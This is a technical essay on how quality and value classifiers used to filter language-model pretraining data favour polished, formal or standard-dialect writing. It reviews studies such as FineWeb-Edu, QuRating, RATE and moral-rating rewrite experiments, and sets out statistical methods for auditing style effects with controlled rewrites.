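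### What an educational filter keeps and removes

The quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, favoured web pages that resembled a reference collection of supposedly good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) applied a copy of this filter to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

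Later filters scored documents against a rubric rather than by resemblance. For FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a team at Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. A classifier trained on these ratings then scored the full corpus, and the team kept pages scoring 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens.

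To see how filtering changed the mix of topics, the team took 50,000 documents from the corpus before filtering and 50,000 from after, grouped them by similarity, and had a language model name the 100 densest groups. The share of documents about education and teaching grew most clearly, and the shares for history, culture and politics also grew. Business, finance and law shrank, as did entertainment, travel and property. Much of this shift fits the purpose of the rubric, since hotel listings, for example, teach a child very little.

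The rubric also rewards polish. A page earns its fourth point partly for "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth requires writing that is easy to follow. A scorer that gives these points for good style is not taking a shortcut as defined here, but the rule still affects whose writing is kept. The team's next test gives some idea of the effect.

The team trained one model on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, then measured each model's perplexity on text from many sources. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a higher number means the text is less like what the model was trained on. The Twitter collection in the table separates posts associated with African American English from posts associated with white speakers.

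| Text | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb | Perplexity, trained on FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, African American English | 247 | 575 | +133% |
| Tweets, white-aligned | 99 | 192 | +95% |
| Reddit, general mix | 23.8 | 29.9 | +25% |
| An "incel" forum | 18.3 | 20.8 | +14% |
| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −16% |

Perplexity rose on both kinds of tweet, but it rose more on the African American English tweets, from 2.5 times as high as on the others before filtering to 3.0 times as high after. The incel forum is one of nine collections of writing from men's communities online, many of them known for hostility to women. Perplexity on those nine rose by between 14% and 32%, far less than on ordinary tweets. The filter therefore seems to have changed how formal the corpus is much more than how hostile it is, which is unsurprising because the rubric doesn't mention hostility.

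These figures don't prove that the classifier penalises dialect. Few people tweet about school subjects such as fractions or photosynthesis, so a scorer that responded only to educational content would also discard most text that resembles tweets. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same lesson in two dialects.

### Rating style separately

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, made style a score of its own. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo 250,000 pairs of short texts and asked which of each pair had the more "polished and beautiful" writing style. They asked separate questions about educational value, facts and trivia, and the expertise a reader would need. A smaller model then learned a rating *s* for each text, such that

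probability that the judge picks B over A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s*_B − *s*_A))

Two texts with equal ratings each win half the time, and a text rated one point higher wins about 73% of the time.

They had GPT-3.5 compare texts in pairs because it was better at that than at rating them one by one. To test this, the team ranked ten texts by style, from an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down to a string of random characters, and measured how closely the model's order matched theirs. The rank correlation was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it rated each text from 1 to 10. Ignoring ties, this means the model put about 40 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order by comparing them, and about 36 by rating each text. The evidence is weak because it comes from ten texts and one old model, but it is relevant to value scores because the usual pipeline rates documents one at a time.

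Comparing documents in pairs can make a judge more consistent without making it judge the right quality. Wettig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore the texts' language and order, but the ratings still favoured English and the judge favoured texts in certain positions. A judge that mistook polish for virtue would presumably make the same mistake when comparing two documents.

Their validation test has a related weakness, because a judge that only recognised the type of document would have done about as well as theirs. Their judge agreed with the team on 97.6% of clear-cut style comparisons, but these compared well-written documents such as fiction, academic papers and famous speeches with documents such as customer reviews, spam, tables and lists.

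Ratings of style and educational value had a correlation of 0.53, so the text that GPT-3.5 rated as better written was often the one it rated as more educational. Either educational text tends to be better written, or GPT-3.5 rewarded style when it should have rated educational value. The results of training models on text selected by each rating suggest that the two ratings contain different information. Selecting by educational value, with some randomness to keep variety, raised average accuracy on ten tasks from 44.9% to 46.7%, while selecting by style in the same way raised it to only 45.0%.

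Wettig and colleagues also read documents at several points on each scale. They found that some highly rated documents were about schools or universities but didn't teach anything, and they call this an educational shortcut. A value score would make the equivalent mistake if it rewarded documents for being about virtue, because a sermon would then score higher than a description of a kind act.

### How selection magnifies a weak correlation

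A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 may sound too weak to matter, but developers usually keep only the extreme end of a scale. Suppose that a value score, on which high means good, and a surface feature such as polish both follow normal distributions, and that together they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*. A document that is *z* standard deviations above the mean on the score is then, on average, *r* × *z* standard deviations above the mean on the feature. So the selected documents have an average feature value of

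*r* × (average score of the selected documents, in standard deviations above the mean)

For a normal distribution, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% average 2.665. If *r* is 0.4:

- the top 10% average 0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70 standard deviations above the mean on the feature;
- the top 1% average 0.4 × 2.665 = 1.07.

About 77% of documents in the top 10% would be more polished than the average page, compared with 50% in the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu's threshold, which kept about 9% of the tokens, is roughly this strict.

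Discarding the worst-scoring 10% of documents changes a corpus much less, raising its average polish by 0.08 standard deviations. But the discarded documents average 0.70 standard deviations below the mean in polish, so a developer who rewrites them instead of deleting them will mostly be rewriting unpolished text.

These results hold whatever the cause of the correlation, but they assume a normal distribution. Harm scores cluster at 0, and most pages contain few moral words while some contain many, so a developer should measure the shift directly on the selected documents and use the formula only as a first estimate.

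Wettig and colleagues' results show how much the strictness of selection matters. They applied their ratings to AboutMe, a collection by Lucy and colleagues (2024) of web pages in which people and organisations describe themselves. In one version they sampled 10% of the pages at random, with a chance proportional to e^(*s*/2), where *s* is the rating in standard deviations. A page rated one standard deviation higher than another was about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. In the other version they took the top 10%. The table gives the percentage of pages on each topic that were kept when pages were selected by writing style. A figure of 10 means that the topic's share of the pages did not change.

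| Topic | Weighted sampling | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Art, galleries | 14 | 31 |
| Writing, books | 14 | 28 |
| Photography | 13 | 25 |
| Online shops | 7 | 2 |
| Cars | 7 | 1 |

A page about art was twice as likely to be kept as a page about cars under weighted sampling, and roughly 30 times as likely when only the top 10% was kept. The formula also predicts a large difference. Under the same normal assumption, weighted sampling raises the average score by a little under 0.5 standard deviations, while taking the top 10% raises it by 1.755. A feature with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore rise by just under 0.2 instead of 0.70.

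When Wettig and colleagues sampled pages with weights based on style scores, they kept 8% of pages by YouTubers and hackers and 16% of those by travel writers. They take this difference as a sign of bias against "internet" language. Selecting for facts or required expertise favoured pages by researchers and removed those by mothers, seamstresses and quilters.

### What one score hides

Idahl and colleagues used their 18 separate ratings to audit 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus that a group of classifiers had sorted. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained pure marketing, padded text with little information, and incomplete documents. Marketing copy is often professionally edited, so it is a plausible example of polish without substance, though the audit didn't test why the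 classifiers placed those pages in the high tier.

Idahl and colleagues also compared German text from different sources. Content quality was "excellent" in 21.4% of PDFs and 2.4% of pages from a filtered web crawl. Educational value was high in 7.4% and 0.6%, respectively. People tend to publish reports and papers as PDFs and casual writing as web pages, so a developer who selected for either rating would get a much larger share of formal documents. Idahl and colleagues cite Myntti and colleagues (2025), who found that choosing training text by register alone can improve or harm a model.

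Rating content quality and safety separately would help with the abuse account. Under the content quality rubric, a document with grammatical errors can still be "adequate" if its meaning is clear, and annotators using the safety rubric are supposed to distinguish discussing harm from promoting it. A developer could therefore keep a roughly written page that warns people about violence and drop a well-written one that recommends cruelty. A single threshold on overall quality might drop the first page and keep the second.

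The ratings are not entirely separate, however. A document needs both error-free grammar and high substantive value to earn "excellent" for content quality, so that rating mixes surface and substance. One model also produces all 18 ratings in a single answer, so a good impression of the writing could affect its rating for safety. Wettig and colleagues asked about their four criteria in separate prompts because GPT-3.5 had done worse when it answered all of them together. Idahl and colleagues trained their models for the combined task, which may have solved the problem, but they measured success by agreement with another model, Gemini 3 Pro. They acknowledge that their models and Gemini could share biases.

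### From quality scores to value scores

Value scores probably favour similar documents, for two reasons. Maini and colleagues labelled pages from the same sample that Hugging Face had used to train its educational classifier. Both teams also built their distilled classifiers on text-embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers that reflects its style as well as its topic. If one classifier can use those numbers to recognise an encyclopedia entry, the other can too.

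Quality rubrics, however, often ask for good writing, so part of the preference for polished text comes from the instructions. The safety rubric doesn't mention spelling, so a scorer that followed it closely could give a misspelled page a perfect score even if quality filters would score it low. The quality studies also used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer scorers may outperform. More direct evidence comes from experiments, described later, that change a text's grammar and ask models for moral ratings.

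Developers also combine the two kinds of score, which can make a preference for polish harder to see. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* post warns that "high quality" has no clear definition and that people can't always recognise it by reading, yet FineWeb-Edu has become a standard starting point. The documents that Maini and colleagues rephrased came from FineWeb-Edu, so an educational filter had already removed much of the informal writing before those documents were scored for safety.

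Suppose that polish and a value score have a correlation of 0.4 across the whole web, and that the educational filter halves the spread of polish. If the relation between them is otherwise unchanged, the correlation within the filtered corpus falls to

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.5²) = 0.2 ÷ 0.938 ≈ 0.21

An auditor who used only the filtered corpus would find about half the correlation, even though the scorer would give each page the same score as before. To learn how the scorer rates the writing that the first filter removed, the auditor also has to score some of the discarded pages.

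## How a rewrite that changes only style tests a score

The auditor could get a less distorted correlation by scoring the discarded pages, but would need a rewriting test to show whether polish affects the score.

### The procedure

1. Choose one feature, such as spelling or moral vocabulary, and write an instruction that names it and lists what has to stay the same.
2. Take a random sample of documents from the corpus that the scorer will rate, and rewrite each one.
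3. Show both versions, in random order, to people who don't know which is the original or how either one scored. Ask whether the conduct, claims, reasons or attitudes differ, and set aside the pairs in which they do.
4. Score each version several times, always on its own, so that the scorer can't compare the two.
5. Subtract the original's average score from the rewrite's, and average these differences over all the pairs.

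Repeated scoring reduces only the scorer's noise. Documents also differ in how much an edit changes their scores, and only a larger sample reduces the error this adds to the average change. If these changes have a standard deviation of 1 point across documents, 400 pairs give a standard error of 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05, so the average is accurate to about 0.1 points either way. With 20 pairs, the standard error is 0.22, however many times the auditor scores each version.

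An average can also hide large score changes that cancel out. If correcting the spelling raised the scores of half the pages by a point and lowered the rest by a point, the average change would be zero, but many pages could cross the filter's cutoff. Those pages are worth counting too.

The reverse test changes the conduct and keeps the style. For example, the last sentence about the kind act could become "She had no heating, so he charged her three times the price." The new version is as plain as the old one but should score much lower.

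### Four versions of the same account

Both tests fit into one experiment. In this hypothetical audit, each of several hundred short accounts has four versions, which describe good or bad conduct in either plain or moral language. Scores run from 0 to 5, and a high score means good.

| Average score | Told plainly | In moral language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
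| Bad conduct | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Difference | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The style effect is the average gain from moral language, (0.6 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 0.85. The content effect is the average gain from good conduct, (1.8 + 1.3) ÷ 2 = 1.55. Moral language also narrows the score gap between good and bad conduct by 0.5, from 1.8 to 1.3.

The content effect shows that the scorer responds to conduct, so a filter that uses it is better than a random one. But wording moves the score more than half as far as conduct does. Suppose the scores in each of the four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the filter keeps everything that scores 3 or above. It then keeps 7% of the accounts of bad conduct told plainly and 45% of those told in moral language. Raising the cutoff to 3.5 cuts the 45% to 23%, but it also cuts the share of plainly told accounts of good conduct that pass,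 from 77% to 55%.

Because of the narrowing of 0.5, subtracting the same amount from every score would not fully correct them. Subtracting 0.85 from the score of every document in moral language would leave the bad ones 0.25 too high and the good ones 0.25 too low. The narrowing may come from the scale's upper limit of 5, because good accounts in moral language already average 4.2 and have little room to rise. If many of them score exactly 5, the limit is probably part of the reason.

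### What language models change besides the style

Writing hundreds of careful rewrites by hand is slow, so auditors will usually have a language model do it. But models tend to change several things at once.

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve student essays and short arguments, then compared the versions on 57 measures. The models shortened the longer texts by an average of 5% to 37%, depending on the collection, and lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. They also used longer words and merged sentences. In the essay collections, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 merged sentences three to eight times per text.

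The same model changed the sentiment of most texts, although the average hardly moved. Of 749 rewrites, 335 became more negative by over 20% of the original's sentiment score and 211 became more positive by over 20%. Average sentiment went from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. (A 20% change can be tiny when the original score is close to zero.)

The arguments may have changed as well. In the three drafts of one set of essays, a classifier labelled 4.9, 6.6 and 8.9 fewer sentences per text as premises. Some of that drop must come from merging sentences, since two premises in one sentence count once. But Huber and Niklaus read a sample and found that Llama 3.1 had invented references for texts that already cited some. An invented reference gives a reader or scorer a new reason to believe the claim.

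Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, though they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. If a scorer also gave the rewrites higher scores, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the length, the vocabulary, the sentiment or the argument.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined edits to one of the same essay collections, in which students discuss self-driving cars. Model edits increased positive wording by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, while human edits usually changed each category of emotion by less than 5%. Because both kinds of wording rose, this is compatible with the nearly unchanged average in *CLEAR*. In one example, the model changed the substance of the essay by removing the drawbacks of self-driving cars altogether.

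The models in these experiments had permission to improve the text, but instructions only to correct or rephrase it can also have side effects. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B such instructions, for example to use "the best syntax and grammar". Their main finding was that rewriting made texts more alike, reducing the variance of writing complexity by 21–50% across datasets and models.

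The rewrites by Sourati and colleagues seemed to preserve meaning. The team measured similarity to the original with an embedding model, and 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Four of them also compared 20 pairs by hand and rated their similarity 2.97 out of 3 on average. Neither check is strict enough for an audit of values. Changing "withhold" to "never withhold" in the defence of cruelty would leave nearly every other word the same, so the embedding similarity would probably be high. Even if all 20 pairs had been perfect, up to 14% of the full set could still have changed in meaning, at 95% confidence. In the four-version example, if 10% of the rewrites accidentally turned bad conduct into good, the average score would rise by 0.1 × 1.55, or about 0.16, without any style effect.

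### How rewriting changed moral predictions

Sourati and colleagues also used Facebook posts by people who had completed a questionnaire on the five moral foundations. They trained classifiers on the original posts to predict whether each writer had scored high or low, then ran the classifiers on rewritten posts. The classifiers predicted strong moral concerns more often for the rewritten posts than for the originals, although the writers' questionnaire answers had not changed. The shift was largest for care.

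The effect sizes, 0.61 overall and 1.54 for care, measure how consistently upward changes outnumbered downward ones across training runs, so a large value doesn't mean that a typical prediction moved far. The classifiers were also weak. Their average F1 for moral values was 0.64 on the original posts and 0.58 on the rewrites, against 0.52 for guessing. Still, light editing in this case made a text look more moral to a classifier, and experiments described later test for the same effect in moral ratings.

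The results for the moral dictionary are less clear. Sourati and colleagues counted the MFD 2.0 words in each author's posts and correlated the counts with the questionnaire scores, before and after three models rewrote the posts under two instructions.

| Words counted | Questionnaire score | Correlation, original posts | Correlation, six rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity, virtue | Purity | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
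| Sanctity, vice | Purity | −0.06 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Care, virtue | Loyalty | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

The correlation for sanctity's virtue words stayed significant in all six versions. The other two correlations, one for sanctity's vice words and one between care words and loyalty, lost significance in all six. Sourati and colleagues treat such losses as signs that rewriting erased the link between words and values. That seems right for sanctity's vice words, which include swear words, because GPT-3.5 removed most of the swearing when it rephrased the posts. The evidence is much weaker for care words and loyalty. With Llama 3, that correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.07 and lost significance only because the estimate was less precise.

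An auditor who asks for better grammar may therefore also get less swearing, and mistake the effect of less swearing for the effect of better grammar. The rewriter's unrequested changes also depend on the text, so the auditor can't measure them once and subtract them everywhere. Sad words became less frequent when GPT-3.5 rephrased the Facebook posts, but much more frequent when it rephrased speeches from the US Congress.

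### Rewriting the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a way to cancel many of these side effects. They studied reward models for chatbots, but the method works for any scorer. They compare the rewrite with a second rewrite, made from the first to restore the original style, instead of with the original text. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both should have corrected spelling, a tidy layout and the words the rewriter tends to use.

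Let moral(*d*) be the rewriter's version of document *d* in moral language, and plain(*d*) its version in plain language. For a document that starts out plain, the difference is

*S*(moral(*d*)) − *S*(plain(moral(*d*)))

For a document that starts out in moral language, it is

*S*(moral(plain(*d*))) − *S*(plain(*d*))

RATE's estimate of the style effect is the average of these differences over all the documents. Reporting the two groups separately is also useful, because adding moral language to a plain page may change its score by a different amount than removing it from a page that has it.

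The method needs two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the style under test. The score then has two parts:

score = *A*(style, substance) + *B*(side effects)

For a plain document, the average difference is

*A*(moral, substance) + average *B* − *A*(plain, substance) − average *B*

The side effects are the same on average in both directions, so the two averages of *B* are equal and cancel, leaving only the effect of the style. The rewriter doesn't have to make identical changes each time, as long as its changes follow the same distribution.

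Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by measuring whether starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. When told to change just the opening, GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after GPT-4o made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give a false effect of 2 points for the consonant, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the team added more typos across the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted further away.

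The extra rewrite costs little, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 at 2024 prices. It also helps check the rewriter. The original and the double rewrite are supposed to have the same style and substance, so if their average scores differ, the rewriter has side effects that affect the scores. The equivalent precaution in the four-version experiment is to have the same model write all four versions, so that the experiment never compares an untouched original with a rewrite.

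For value scores, the assumption about direction is more doubtful. A model will probably lengthen the text when adding moral language and shorten it when removing moral language. The difference in length would then remain after both rewrites, and RATE would count its effect as part of the effect of moral language. The auditor can check for this by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites, and can ask for versions of equal length if they differ. Additivity can also fail, for example when scores near 5 have no room to rise. But the method allows moral language to raise the scores of bad conduct more than those of good conduct, as in the hypothetical audit, as long as the rewriter doesn't change the conduct.

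Rewriting twice also fails to correct for a change in substance if the second rewrite reverses it along with the style. When GPT-4o was asked to make a description of a criminal justice degree negative, it changed what the degree "is able to" do to what it is "unable to" do. When asked to make the description positive again, it restored the original claim. The reward model scored the original 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the double rewrite 0.109. Under RATE, the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites counts as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version makes the opposite claim. A second rewrite therefore doesn't make the blind check any less necessary.

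Some documents don't suit the test. When a neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten twice to change its sentiment, it became a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A price list rewritten in moral language would probably be just as odd, so an auditor should sample documents where the feature makes sense.

Later work tries to prevent side effects instead of cancelling them. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model first quotes the exact words that show a behaviour. A rewriter then edits the text around those words, with instructions to keep everything else as close to the original as possible, including length, style and even errors. Small edits are also easier for people to check. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters approved of edits such as "i" to "I" and "not mix"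 to "remain separate", but gave low marks to one that replaced "Sorry" with a whole sentence about self-protection.

### Which edits change only the style?

One might object that style and moral content can't always be separated, and that perhaps no edit is purely stylistic. Writers often express contempt through tone, for example. Putting quotation marks around one word turns "She is ill again" into "She is 'ill' again", which implies that she is lying.

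The objection is right about such edits, but it doesn't extend to all of them. Substance includes attitudes, so an edit that adds or removes contempt changes the substance, however small it is. Correcting "dont" to "don't" doesn't. A workable rule is that an edit is style-only if readers of either version would give the same answers to four questions:

- What did the people in the document do?
- What does the writer claim, and for what reasons?
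- What does the writer recommend?
- What attitude does the writer show towards the people involved?

To apply the rule strictly, an auditor can give each version to a different group of readers. Readers of different versions should agree about as often as readers of the same version do. The auditor should settle the questions before seeing any scores, to avoid being tempted to reclassify an edit that gave an awkward result. The feature must also be one the rubric ignores, which rules out tone for the rubric in *Safety Pretraining*.

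| Document | Edit | Style-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse account | "he use to take my phone" becomes "He used to take my phone" | Yes |
| Abuse account | "dont wait like i did" becomes "Seek help promptly" | No, it removes the writer's regret |
| Kind act | "he said no" becomes "he selflessly said no" | No, it adds a claim about his motive |
| Defence of cruelty | Delete "This respects his dignity" | No, it removes a reason |
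| Defence of cruelty | "This respects his dignity" becomes "This treats him like a grown man" | Probably, since the reason survives in plainer words |

Moral vocabulary is the hardest feature to test under this rule, because moral words usually make a claim. One solution is to put them in names, where they make no claim. For example, Mrs Okafor could live in Dignity Court, and Dan could work for Compassion Plumbing. Nobody's conduct or motives change, so if the score rises, the scorer is responding to the words themselves. This tests only the crudest form of the shortcut, because a scorer could ignore such names and still give cruelty a higher score when the writer calls it compassionate.

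When an edit is less clear-cut, people can rate both versions for comparison. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs of chatbot answers that differed in one feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred an answer laid out as a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and for vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

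These judgments concerned which answer was better, not which had better values. For a value score, people would rate both versions on the rubric, and the auditor would subtract the human difference from the scorer's:

excess style effect = (*S*(*d′*) − *S*(*d*)) − (*H*(*d′*) − *H*(*d*))

Here *H* is the average human rating. If moral language raises the scorer's ratings by 0.85 and human ratings by 0.30, the excess is 0.55. Human ratings may have risen because the edit slightly changed the substance, or because moral words sway people too. If readers answer the four questions the same way for both versions, the moral words probably swayed the human raters, and the full 0.85 is the better estimate of the scorer's style effect.

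## What rewriting experiments found about moral ratings

Several teams have edited short texts about moral conduct and compared how language models judged the versions. They changed grammar, background details, viewpoint, pronouns or moral vocabulary. Most of the texts were single sentences or personal dilemmas, and none of the teams used a value rubric for web documents.

### Grammatical errors

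In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models confuse different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences, each describing one act, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. Each sentence had four versions, with no grammatical errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, both from −10 to 10. Language models rated the sentences on both scales, in separate prompts.

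| Sentence | Human grammar rating | Human moral rating |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. The correlation was much higher for some models, at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. These correlations can't show whether good grammar raised the moral ratings, as one sentence in the paper says, or good deeds raised the grammar ratings.

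Comparing each of a model's ratings with the human ratings shows which one went wrong.

| Model and rating | Correlation with human moral ratings | Correlation with human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, moral | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, grammar | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B, moral | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B, grammar | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, moral | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini, grammar | 0.12 | 0.96 |
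| Claude Opus 4.6, moral | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, grammar | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The moral ratings follow human moral ratings closely and are almost unrelated to grammar. But the grammar ratings of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B depend partly on morality. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which should be "savings".

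A correlation near zero is compatible with a small penalty for bad grammar, because the acts being rated vary so much. Suppose moral ratings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and the worst grammar lowers a sentence's rating by one point compared with correct grammar, with equal steps in between. This would add only about 0.05 to the correlation. Qwen2.5 7B's correlation of 0.06 is 0.01 above the human one. If the model penalised bad grammar more than people did, the extra penalty was probably well under one point on a 20-point scale.

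This is evidence against the simple claim that polished writing gets higher moral ratings, and it is especially relevant because Maini and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini to score web text for safety. The sentences are an imperfect test, though. Their errors resemble those of someone learning English rather than the dialect of the abuse account. A few of the worst versions also add words, and one version of the sentence about the attack ends in "evilly".

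The reverse effect can mislead an audit. An auditor who measured polish by having Qwen2.5 7B rate each page's grammar would get higher ratings for pages about good conduct. Polish would then seem to correlate with high value scores, even if every page had the same number of errors. Counting the errors with a grammar checker avoids this. Filtering for writing quality has a similar problem, since a model like this one might give the abuse account a lower writing score because of the cruelty it describes.

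Cho and colleagues report the confusion mainly in open models, but their full results include a commercial exception, GPT-3.5. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with human moral ratings, the highest of any chat model they list. The correlation was below 0.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some fairly recent open models still had the problem, including OLMo 3.1 32B at 0.39.

One result does suggest that good grammar can raise a text's moral score, and it comes from embedding models, which developers use to build distilled classifiers. These models don't give ratings, so Cho and colleagues measured how far each sentence's embedding lay along a direction meant to represent morality. For Google's Gemini embedding model, this measure correlated at 0.53 with human moral ratings and 0.33 with human grammar ratings. For OpenAI's embedding model, the correlations were 0.82 and −0.01.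 The Gemini result is weak evidence, because the direction meant to represent grammar in that model correlated at −0.09 with human grammar ratings, so the method may not have isolated either quality. Still, a classifier built on such embeddings could behave differently from a chat model that rates the same text.

### Prices, unusual sentences and ablation

Cho and colleagues also replaced the grammatical errors with background objects at four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wore either a cheap Casio or a Patek Philippe. Price had almost no effect on moral ratings either. For every chat model listed, the correlation between the ratings and the logarithm of the price was between −0.05 and 0.01.

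When asked to rate the value of the object, however, many models gave higher ratings if the act was good. Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the actual price. GPT-5.4 Nano had not confused grammar with morality, but its price and moral ratings still correlated at 0.46. The wording of the prompt, which was to "rate the sentence" by the value of the goods in it, may have contributed.

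Unusual wording explains little of the overlap between moral and grammar ratings. Harmful acts and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual in text, so models might give both low ratings for that reason. To check this, the team measured each sentence's perplexity. Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings fell as perplexity rose (−0.59), but its moral ratings hardly did (−0.15). The other published figures imply a correlation of about 0.47 between the two ratings with perplexity held constant. (The paper prints 0.0491, probably a misplaced decimal point, since a correlation that small could not be significant with 68 sentences.) In a new set of sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation was 0.40.

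The team then tested for a causal link by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for 48 good deeds and for 48 bad ones, and treated the difference as a morality direction *d*, scaled to length 1. While the model rated grammar or price, they changed each activation *x* at a chosen layer to

*x′* = *x* − 2(*d* · *x*)*d*

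The factor of 2 reverses the part of *x* that lies along *d*, whereas a factor of 1 would remove it. Cho and colleagues used 2 because removal alone had given unreliable results in their checks.

After this change in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings agreed better with human ones, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its ratings of animal sizes, a control task, did not change consistently. The moral signal therefore seems to have interfered with the grammar and price ratings, although choosing the best of many layers tends to inflate the correlation. Reversing a signal can also cancel one bias by adding an opposite one, so the result doesn't show that removing the signal would be enough.

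Models that had only been pretrained had the same overlap in their activations. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary language, in which "good" can describe a deed, a sentence or a bargain.

### Details, viewpoint and persuasion in longer dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used longer and messier texts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Four other models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and could decline to give a verdict.

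There were three kinds of edits. Surface edits removed one sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Viewpoint edits retold the whole story in the first or third person. Persuasion edits added a short remark meant to shift the blame. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The last column gives the percentage of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree.

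| Model | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion | Unedited, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare two different measures when they conclude that surface edits changed verdicts about as often as chance did (7.5% versus 8.3%). The 8.3% is how often three runs disagreed at all, while the 7.5% is how often one run on the edited post differed from the majority verdict of three runs on the original. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only 12% of the time.

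When a model switches between two verdicts, the second rate is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. Chance alone would then change about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, so surface edits probably did have a small effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where surface edits changed 7.3% of verdicts and chance alone would change 1.3% to 2.6%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because removing a sentence can remove a relevant fact. None of the surface edits changed spelling, grammar or register, so they did not test the effect of polish.

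Viewpoint edits had a much larger effect, but viewpoint itself may explain only a small part of it. Retelling the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but retelling them in the first person changed 21.3%, even though the originals were already in the first person. The 6-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of switching from first to third person. In both retellings, Gemini also reworded the whole post and removed the forum's vocabulary, and the judging prompt changed to suit the new format. These shared changes probably account for most of the effect.

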